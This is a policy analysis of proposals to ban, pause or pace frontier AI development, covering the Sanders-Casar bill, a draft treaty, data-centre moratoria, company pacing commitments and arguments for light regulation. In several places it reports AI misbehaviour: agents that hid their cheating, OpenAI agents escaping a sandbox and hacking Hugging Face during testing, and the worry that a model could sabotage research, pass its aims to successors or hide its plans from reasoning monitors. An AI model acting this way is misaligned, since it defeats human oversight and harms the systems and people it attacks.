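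The Statement replaces the letter's time limit with conditions, and it prohibits less, since a company could train a model far beyond GPT-4 without building superintelligence. The second condition gives the public a say even if the scientists are satisfied, since people might reject a safe superintelligence because it would take their jobs or concentrate power. But the Statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met, or how much disagreement a "broad" consensus allows. Expert estimates now differ so widely that a determined minority could probably keep the prohibition in place for a long time.

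The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make the demand criminal law. Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 with a one-page summary and unveiled the full bill on 23 September. It is stricter than the Statement in that it would ban superintelligence permanently, with no equivalent of the Statement's two conditions. It would also temporarily halt work on less capable systems, which the Statement does not cover.

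That temporary halt would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026).

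The staffing condition gives a lot of power to whoever controls appointments and budgets. Congress could prolong the pause for years by refusing to fund the department, without voting to extend it. An administration that wanted development to resume could hire quickly and write weak rules.

Under Sanders's bill, a person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as a legal action that would force it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Sanders's office defends the halt partly by quoting the companies' promises. Meta and OpenAI had both said that they would stop developing a system if they could not make it safe, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The bill would make stopping compulsory,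 and companies would no longer decide when to do it.

A researcher on OpenAI's safety staff and a software engineer at Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, which also gave it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, saying a more measured approach was necessary. The day before the sponsors unveiled the bill, Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence rather than restrain it, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

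### Two definitions, and the models they would catch

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the unveiling. The 3 September summary defined it as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The 23 September release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains" and does not mention easy modification.

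Each change makes the ban narrower. Researchers usually distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning rather than surpass it. Replacing "match" with "exceeds" keeps AGI out of a permanent ban. "Most domains" is also harder to satisfy than "a broad range", which could mean a few dozen tasks out of thousands.

Both versions have a second test, based on what a system could do to people. The first version covered a system able to disempower humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. The later one adds the destruction of humanity and, in the release, drops "undermining". Without that word, the test no longer covers a propaganda system that might undermine a government without coming close to superintelligence.

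The first test would be hard to apply, as current models show. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had used the company's Claude model to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Yet the same month Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any of the tasks drawn from its own everyday work. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

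Under the September summary, a prosecutor could plausibly have argued that these models were already illegal, because they match or exceed most people at mathematics, programming and many other tasks, which might well count as a broad range. The argument is harder to make under the later wording, but it still depends on which people the court compares the models with. Epoch AI's results suggest that the models do not outperform skilled professionals across most domains, though they might outperform an average adult with no training in the task. Courts would also have to decide how to count domains and whether to include physical or social skills.

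A crime that carries a 20-year sentence needs a clearer boundary than the definition of superintelligence provides. The temporary pause has a clearer one in its compute threshold, because a developer can count the operations before it starts training. During the pause, that threshold would probably determine whether most training runs were legal, and the definition of superintelligence would become critical only when the new department began issuing charters.

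The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" might affect companies sooner. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with these characteristics, which include the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions, or substantially help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan describes self-modification in the bill's summary as a warning sign to watch for, which would be a weaker rule than a ban. If deception alone were enough for a ban, the ban would cover existing systems, including the agents that hid their cheating in July.

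Calls for a ban grew louder after the Riemann announcement. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Common Dreams reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. Hinton had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

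### An international agreement to stop training and research

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would go further than the Sanders-Casar bill. The United States and China would lead a coalition, through an executive council that other powerful states could join. The coalition would divide training runs into three classes by size:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
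| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders-Casar pause would begin, and developers had already exceeded it by 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could lawfully train another model with that much compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would be a worse mistake than setting it too low. To make the limits enforceable, the coalition would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

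Limits on training alone would soon weaken, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third every year. After four years at that rate, a developer would need only 1/81 as much, so a lawful run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train today. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year, which would shorten the four years to about two and a half. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave about two years' worth of improvement at once.

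The treaty would therefore restrict research as well. It would forbid work on more capable general-purpose AI and work that could help people evade the monitoring. Developers of medium-sized models could use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and want the treaty's restrictions to be as narrow as possible, with explicit exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden work. But the treaty would end much of the ordinary science those people do. It could also expand to cover other approaches to AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

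During the halt, people could keep using existing AI systems, companies could keep selling them, and data centres could keep running them under supervision. This would be much less disruptive than switching AI off, and alignment researchers could keep studying real models.

But the permission depends on existing models being safe to run, which was easier to assume in 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before anyone trained a system that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. If such a system already exists when governments sign, they will also need controls on its use, and the treaty mainly covers training. Models now write most of the leading developers' code, and Amodei thinks one of them could threaten critical infrastructure. Each further year of development makes this permission, the treaty's most attractive concession, harder to grant. In 2025 Scher and colleagues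 thought the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but they also wrote that the political will did not exist.

### Stopping buildings instead of research

Sanders had tried a more indirect method in March 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, or S. 4214. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading any data centre that develops or runs AI models at scale. It would also cover other sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the halt was meant to allow time for strong federal rules.

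Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws on several subjects and expressly ended the moratorium. One law would have to set a safety standard requiring the federal government to review and approve AI products before release. The others would have to prevent job losses from AI, share the industry's wealth with the public, protect consumers from higher electricity bills, let local communities reject a site, and secure union jobs. A dispute over subsidies could therefore prolong the moratorium even after Congress had resolved the safety concerns.

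Unlike a ban on research or training, a ban on construction limits how much computing power the industry has, not what it does with that power. Under S. 4214, a company could move its existing chips from serving customers to training a new model, and its researchers could keep improving their methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a company with a fixed stock of machines could still train models each year that would have needed three times as much compute the year before. The ban on upgrades would hurt developers more than a ban on new sites alone, because it would stop them from putting better chips in old buildings.

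The bill would also affect companies that pose no danger of creating superintelligence. A hospital that wanted more capacity to run an existing diagnostic model might have to wait, even though nobody was training a model. By contrast, Scher and colleagues' treaty allows the machines to run but forbids particular uses of them.

S. 4214 would require the government to block exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Because those laws must cover so much, including labour standards and public control over new sites, this would probably stop sales to nearly every country.

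### What the polls measure

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, though the share varies with the question. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

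Pollsters can make concern look larger or smaller by choosing which answers to add together. Quinnipiac's 73% includes people who are only somewhat concerned. Another AP-NORC poll, which the Los Angeles Times reported in September, found 53% of Americans concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. It counted only those who were "extremely" or "very" concerned. Part of the gap between the two figures comes from this difference in cut-off, so comparing them directly could overstate how much more Americans worry about extinction than about AI's environmental effects.

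None of these figures comes from a question about stopping development. A person who thinks AI is moving too fast might favour a moratorium, slower development under binding standards, or simply fewer data centres nearby. To measure support for a moratorium, a pollster would have to describe the policy, say how long it would last, and mention what people might give up, such as new medical treatments. Sanders can fairly say that much of the public shares his worry, but there is not yet evidence that it supports his bill.

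## Proposals that combine a pause with standards

A government can also halt a technology temporarily and let it resume once rules exist. The temporary halt in the Sanders-Casar bill would work this way. Researchers and AI companies have proposed milder versions, most of which would slow development rather than stop it. Biologists have paused work and resumed it under rules at least twice, so there is some record of how this approach works.

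### Two pauses in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but researchers appear to have complied, and they could carry on with other work.

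About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the postponed experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated danger. The precautions included sealed laboratories and bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, issued similar guidelines, which set four levels of laboratory containment and still prohibited the most dangerous experiments. An institution that ignored them could lose its grants. The dangers turned out to be smaller than Berg's group had feared, and the NIH later relaxed the rules.

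The other pause began in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. The US government stopped funding new "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. It commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and asked an advisory board for recommendations. In December 2017 the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of funding until officials had written a stricter policy.

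Both pauses were narrow. Biologists could name the forbidden experiments in advance, and few of them had a commercial reason to continue. The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding funding, but the guidelines did not bind private companies. AI developers fund their own research, so they have no grants to lose, and they compete for leads of a few months.

The biologists also had good reason to trust their containment, because a weakened bacterium is harmless even if somebody spills it. AI developers' nearest equivalent is the sandbox, and OpenAI's agents broke out of one in July 2026. The comparison with AI therefore holds better for the sequence, a limited halt while experts write rules, than for the conditions that made it work. The second pause also shows that agreeing on rules can take years, since the government took more than three to settle on a replacement.

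### Four ways to slow American developers

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day. Willison (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded a rival, among the signatories.

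The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter asked for mechanisms to be prepared for later use, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, a point the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Someone who thought a slowdown premature could therefore sign, so the letter is better evidence of worry inside the companies than of support for any particular policy.

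The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, supplied some possible mechanisms a week later in *How to pace the US frontier*. Its researchers had spent less than a week on them and called them tentative. They describe four options:

| Option | Rule | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | No company may improve its frontier models, including those it uses only in-house | That all computing power goes to serving customers |
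| Compute shares | At least 70% of compute goes to customers and at least 25% to published safety research | How the company divides its machines |
| Time lag | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | What people inside the company use newer models for |
| Risk ceiling | The company's operations must stay below a set chance of catastrophe | The company's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its systems are safe enough |

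A temporary pause could begin with almost no preparation, because auditors would only have to confirm that no machines are training models. The AI Futures Project regards it as a stopgap. During the pause, companies could stockpile training data, and their researchers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

Compute shares would let a company resume training on the remaining 5% of its machines while it kept earning money from customers. The share reserved for safety research would be hard to enforce, because much AI research improves both safety and capability, and a company understands its own projects better than a regulator does. The company would therefore have to publish the code and results from this share, so auditors would not have to classify the projects. If it used the share to build a better model, it would be paying for work that its competitors could also use.

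Publication might lead safety researchers to avoid testing the company's best methods for fear of giving them away. The AI Futures Project would therefore start the safety share at about 5%, raise it once the arrangement worked, and let auditors approve exceptions. A company could get around the customer share by selling access to an outside firm, which would use the model to produce training data and sell the data back. The rules would have to forbid buying such data.

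The time lag directly targets recursive self-improvement. A developer could sell a new model at once but would have to use older models for its own AI research. The public could then use a new model before it helped build its successor, whereas today developers usually have it first. The lag would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or pass its aims to the next model. Auditors would have a harder job under this proposal because they would have to decide which uses count as AI research.

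The AI Futures Project would adopt the options roughly in order of difficulty, starting with the pause and choosing either compute shares or the time lag, but not both. It thinks a well-run risk ceiling would be best. Fixed compute shares provide most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, but the project's researchers would prefer to have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can do more of the safety research. A time lag fits this preference better because it slows progress more at higher levels of capability.

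A risk ceiling also rewards precautions other than slowing down. If a company catches its model trying to pass its own aims on to the next model, slower training might help a little, but withdrawing the model would help much more. A ceiling would give the company a reason to withdraw it, and to choose a safer design that costs more to run.

The disadvantage of a risk ceiling is that somebody has to estimate the risk. Companies would press the assessors to be lenient, and a government could use a biased estimate to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are cruder, but they apply equally to every company, and cheating is easier to prove. A ceiling on present risk might also do little for alignment research that takes many years to produce results.

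All the researchers want aggressive pacing by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree on whether aggressive pacing is worth starting now, but all support a moderate trial.

### One percent a month

The AI Futures Project uses a hypothetical case to show how a risk ceiling might work. In it, AI developed at full speed would take 1.5 years to go from automating all coding to beating top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Assessors in this scenario put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time at 75%. They think safety rules could reduce it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, a 40% risk averages roughly 1% per company per month.

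The figure is a catastrophe hazard, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if none has happened yet. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries an independent 1% risk, the chance of avoiding a takeover throughout is 0.99⁵⁴, or about 58%, which leaves a 42% chance of a takeover. The same calculation gives a risk of about 2.5% per company per month for the full-speed case.

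The calculation assumes the transition still takes 18 months, but pacing is meant to lengthen it. If it took 30 months, three companies at 1% a month would run a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the ceiling would have to fall to just under 0.6%. Extra time reduces the total risk only if the monthly risk falls faster than the number of months grows, so a regulator would have to set the ceiling and the timetable together. The AI Futures Project expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, and would set the maximum for any single month above the average.

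The researchers compare their figure of one percent a month with the Federal Aviation Administration's limit, which is a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. One percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, some 14,000 times higher, and the accident could be human extinction. The AI Futures Project admits that its threshold is enormously high, but thinks companies might struggle to meet even this one because their systems would be changing so quickly. Amodei's comparison with aircraft certification fits the procedure, in which inspectors can refuse approval, much better than it fits the level of safety anyone expects to reach.

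### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei called for slower development on 12 September 2026 in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Singh's (2026) *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* reports that he also feared a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to improve alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he did not want companies to stop training.

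His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether it followed the practices it claimed to follow. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with China in four stages, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*.

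Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Limits on progress are harder to arrange legally, because competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law, and Amodei said companies would need the government's help. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws had already asked the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately. They thought such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

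On 30 November Amodei published a second part, in which he asked for legislation on five points. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, lists them in detail:

- A developer would assess a model's risks before training it or using it in-house, as well as before releasing it.
- A government agency or licensed outsiders would test the model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.
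- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
- A significantly more capable model could not help improve future models for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen.
- A qualified agency, such as CAISI, would set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one without the required safeguards, even if it posed no imminent danger.

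This is much stricter than the framework Anthropic published in June, under which the agency would generally have acted after a release. It would also cover testing, which is when the summer's break-ins happened. Amodei's position on state laws also changed. In the passages thezvi quotes, he says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further, and that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

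The newest idea is the waiting period, which Amodei compares to a control rod that slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* in The Straits Times. That effect could compound if each new model can start work on its successor immediately.

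A model that finished training on 1 January could not begin helping with its successor until April under a 90-day wait, or until October under the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag. Because each model must wait before it works on the next, a 90-day rule would allow at most about four rounds of self-improvement a year. But it would not limit how much more capable the models became in each round. The capability thresholds are meant to do that, and without them a developer could make fewer but larger jumps. Somebody must also decide what counts as "significantly" more capable, or a company could avoid the wait by advancing in small steps.

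### Commitments to stop at a set level

Companies had been promising to pause under certain conditions long before Amodei asked for a law. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place or stop until they are. Anthropic published the first well-known set of these commitments in September 2023. Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies had followed within a few months.

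*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defended the roughness of these early commitments. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic soon afterwards, compared them to the first version of a software product, released to find its faults. He argued that research alone might take decades to produce mature rules, so companies should try imperfect ones and keep revising them. He wanted critics to focus less on a commitment's rigor and more on how often the company revised it and whether the company resolved the questions it had left open.

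Companies have revised their commitments, sometimes by loosening them. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind, arguing that if careful developers stopped, less careful ones would set the pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that all the companies might be safer if they all slowed down, but each gains by continuing. Companies are therefore most likely to weaken or drop a voluntary commitment when keeping it would put them at the greatest disadvantage. A law could remove that pressure among the companies it covers.

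OpenAI did act on its commitments in August 2026. On 7 August it paused some work on an unreleased model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI cited Astra and the Hugging Face break-in as signs of growing risk. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, and its largest planned run remained on hold while smaller ones continued.

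During the pause, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring, which added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. Staff were expected to stop any activity that set off a serious alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). OpenAI officials admitted that one of the main remedies, reading a model's written reasoning, might miss a model that did not write down its plans (The Standard, *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing*).

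Astra was in public use by 12 September, when Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded its withdrawal (The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026). The commitment had worked as designed, since OpenAI halted at a danger level, added safeguards and then resumed. But OpenAI had itself set the danger level, chosen the safeguards and decided when they were good enough. Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared standards and that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*).

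Anthropic announced in Amodei's November essay that it was postponing its own pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January, and would wait longer if not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models for the time being and barred the use of each new one to improve its successors for 14 days, a fraction of the wait that Amodei wants Congress to require. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to security and safeguards, more than 100 other employees were following them, and smaller research projects continued. The company also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

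Sceptics online suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint. Outsiders cannot easily tell a missed schedule from deliberate restraint. Moving that many engineers is expensive, which supports the company's account, but only evaluators with access to its plans could confirm the motive. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is much shorter than the extra year or two he had said could greatly reduce the risk.

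Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They still think it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Their limit concerns the end point of development rather than its pace, which Amodei's waiting period addresses.

### Objections from both sides

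People who want a ban think pacing would leave the dangerous step legal. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He has a point about the waiting period, since four rounds of self-improvement a year could still transform the technology if each round were large. He is less persuasive about the plan as a whole, because an agency that could block training could stop such a round. Whether it would do so depends on where it set the thresholds, which Amodei does not specify. Representative Ro Khanna wants Congress itself to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties.

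Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so regulators who judge models one at a time may endorse reckless companies. The group's own preferred option was a ceiling that depends on such judgments, though it had already warned in August that a badly run ceiling could displace rules that are harder to game. Compute shares and time lags avoid much of this difficulty, because an auditor can enforce them without knowing how dangerous a model is.

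Other critics doubt that Anthropic wants what its chief executive asks for. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI agrees with many of the November proposals. But he says that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have backed, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophe was imminent. He suggests turning Amodei's essay into a bill and seeing whether the company supports it. Thezvi worries more narrowly that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

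Opponents of regulation argue that such proposals amount to a pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, that Amodei explains at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it off. The November outline gives some grounds for this concern, because an agency could substantially lengthen the waiting period or demand safeguards that no company yet knew how to build, and development above that level would stop without a vote in Congress. Legislators could reduce this risk by capping the extensions and letting courts review the requirements. But a cap might force the agency to let a model proceed before anyone could control it, which is what supporters of a moratorium fear.

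HotAir adds that the rules would bind only American companies while Chinese companies kept releasing new models. It also says that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in sample legislation Anthropic circulated is about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use. The threshold matters less than it seems, because Anthropic's published framework also exempts companies below a certain revenue or research budget. The complaint about China is more serious, and Amodei partly agrees with it.

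He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if every country stopped together. Thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would show whether he disagrees with supporters of a moratorium mostly about whether other countries would join, or about how dangerous the technology is and how much people would lose by waiting.

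## The case for light regulation, and what rules cost innovation

Many opponents of both policies accept that AI could do serious harm. They think that companies already have good reasons to prevent it, and that an approval process would slow all developers, even careful ones, for an uncertain gain in safety.

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made this case the day after Amodei first called for slower development, in a post reprinted by Townhall (2026). He replied, "Go ahead," and argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier. If their unreleased models frighten them, they can slow down without federal permission, an antitrust exemption or a new approval process. He thought they would sacrifice little by doing so, because a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face "massive product-liability exposure"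 and customers already punish companies for unpredictable models. After the Hugging Face break-in, he wrote, trading some raw power for reliability was good business.

Sacks is right that a company can act alone, as OpenAI did in August and Anthropic did in November. But with rivals only months behind, a long pause by the two leaders might just change who leads. Sacks also told the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence, but he dismissed their request for the antitrust relief that such an agreement might need. Two days later, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for such exemptions (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*).

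Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took a similar position on 15 September. He wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, and that any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind. He gave Meta's delay of its Muse agent as an example, writing, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." He also said that Meta devotes the "significant majority" of its compute to serving people. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he called this one of the best ways to develop AI safely. Meta's allocation resembles the compute shares that the AI Futures Project proposed, except that Meta sets its own share and can change it, and no auditor checks it.

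### Whether lawsuits can replace approval

Liability applies after harm occurs. A company that sells a dangerous product may have to compensate the people it injures, so it has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the injuries they would prevent. Officials do not have to understand the product in advance, and companies do not have to wait for approval before selling it.

Some of the best evidence for this argument comes from medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts them into three classes by risk, and its approval has often protected manufacturers from lawsuits. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) compared types of device that the FDA had moved to a lighter class with similar types it had not. When the FDA moved devices such as ventilator tubing from the middle class to the lightest, patent filings rose by 40%, the prices of procedures that used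 the devices fell by 25%, and reports of injuries and malfunctions also fell.

Rogers thinks safety improved because the manufacturers had lost their protection from lawsuits. Safety improved most among large firms, which cannot easily escape damages by going bankrupt. In a later round of deregulation, the manufacturers had no such protection to lose, and safety hardly changed.

The devices in the study were established products, and the FDA had years of injury reports showing which ones were fairly safe. Rogers finds the case for testing before sale stronger for risky, groundbreaking products, and a new frontier model is closer to those than ventilator tubing is. The finding about bankruptcy also limits the argument, because an AI company can lose no more than it owns. The threat of damages therefore gives it little extra reason to prevent a disaster that would cost many times that amount.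 If people permanently lost control of an AI system, there might also be no courts left to hear a lawsuit.

Meta's own record shows that liability can be expensive for a company but slow to take effect. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $18 billion to settle state lawsuits alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. A settlement that large would worry any AI developer, but it came long after children had started using the products.

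AI agents raise a further difficulty because a developer may say it never told the agent to do harm. Sacks says existing rules already hold AI companies responsible. White's *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* reports that Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, warned against excusing a company because an agent "did the bad thing". Courts or legislators will have to decide how far a developer is responsible for an agent that ignores its instructions, and the deterrent is uncertain until they do.

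Sacks objected in particular to an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Rogers's results support this objection, since a weak approval can make a product less safe if it also protects the manufacturer from liability. But legislators can impose a standard without that protection, as Amodei proposed in November.

### Catastrophe as an unproven prediction

Sacks also calls the premise that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. A developer can produce a new model in months, but hospitals and banks take much longer to reorganise their work around it, and they move most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Society therefore has time, they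 argue, to notice and correct problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can make a model safe by changing the model alone. A model asked to write a persuasive email may not be able to tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so much of the defence has to come from email filters and cautious recipients. Narayanan and Kapoor call their approach resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because a society that relies on those policies would be more fragile if they failed.

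Resilience is useful whether or not governments also restrict AI, since better-defended computers are harder for anyone to attack. The argument from slow adoption is less reassuring. OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face's servers whether or not Hugging Face had adopted them. AI companies also adopt new models fastest, and recursive self-improvement would begin there.

The writer Adam Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", under which governments would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reply that people who support this approach usually doubt, without saying so, that AI will become very powerful. They argue that some regulation would be inevitable if AI became about as important to national security as nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone would let private citizens buy freely. They do not think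 this justifies banning AI now, because a powerful system might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and nobody can yet show whether the risks outweigh such benefits.

### Preparing to regulate later

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate well. Governments would hire experts, collect information from developers, pay for independent testing and protect employees who report dangers. Recruiting staff and setting up secure testing take years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably regulate badly. Winter and Bullock think the stakes are high enough to justify this spending even if there were a 95% chance of wasting it.

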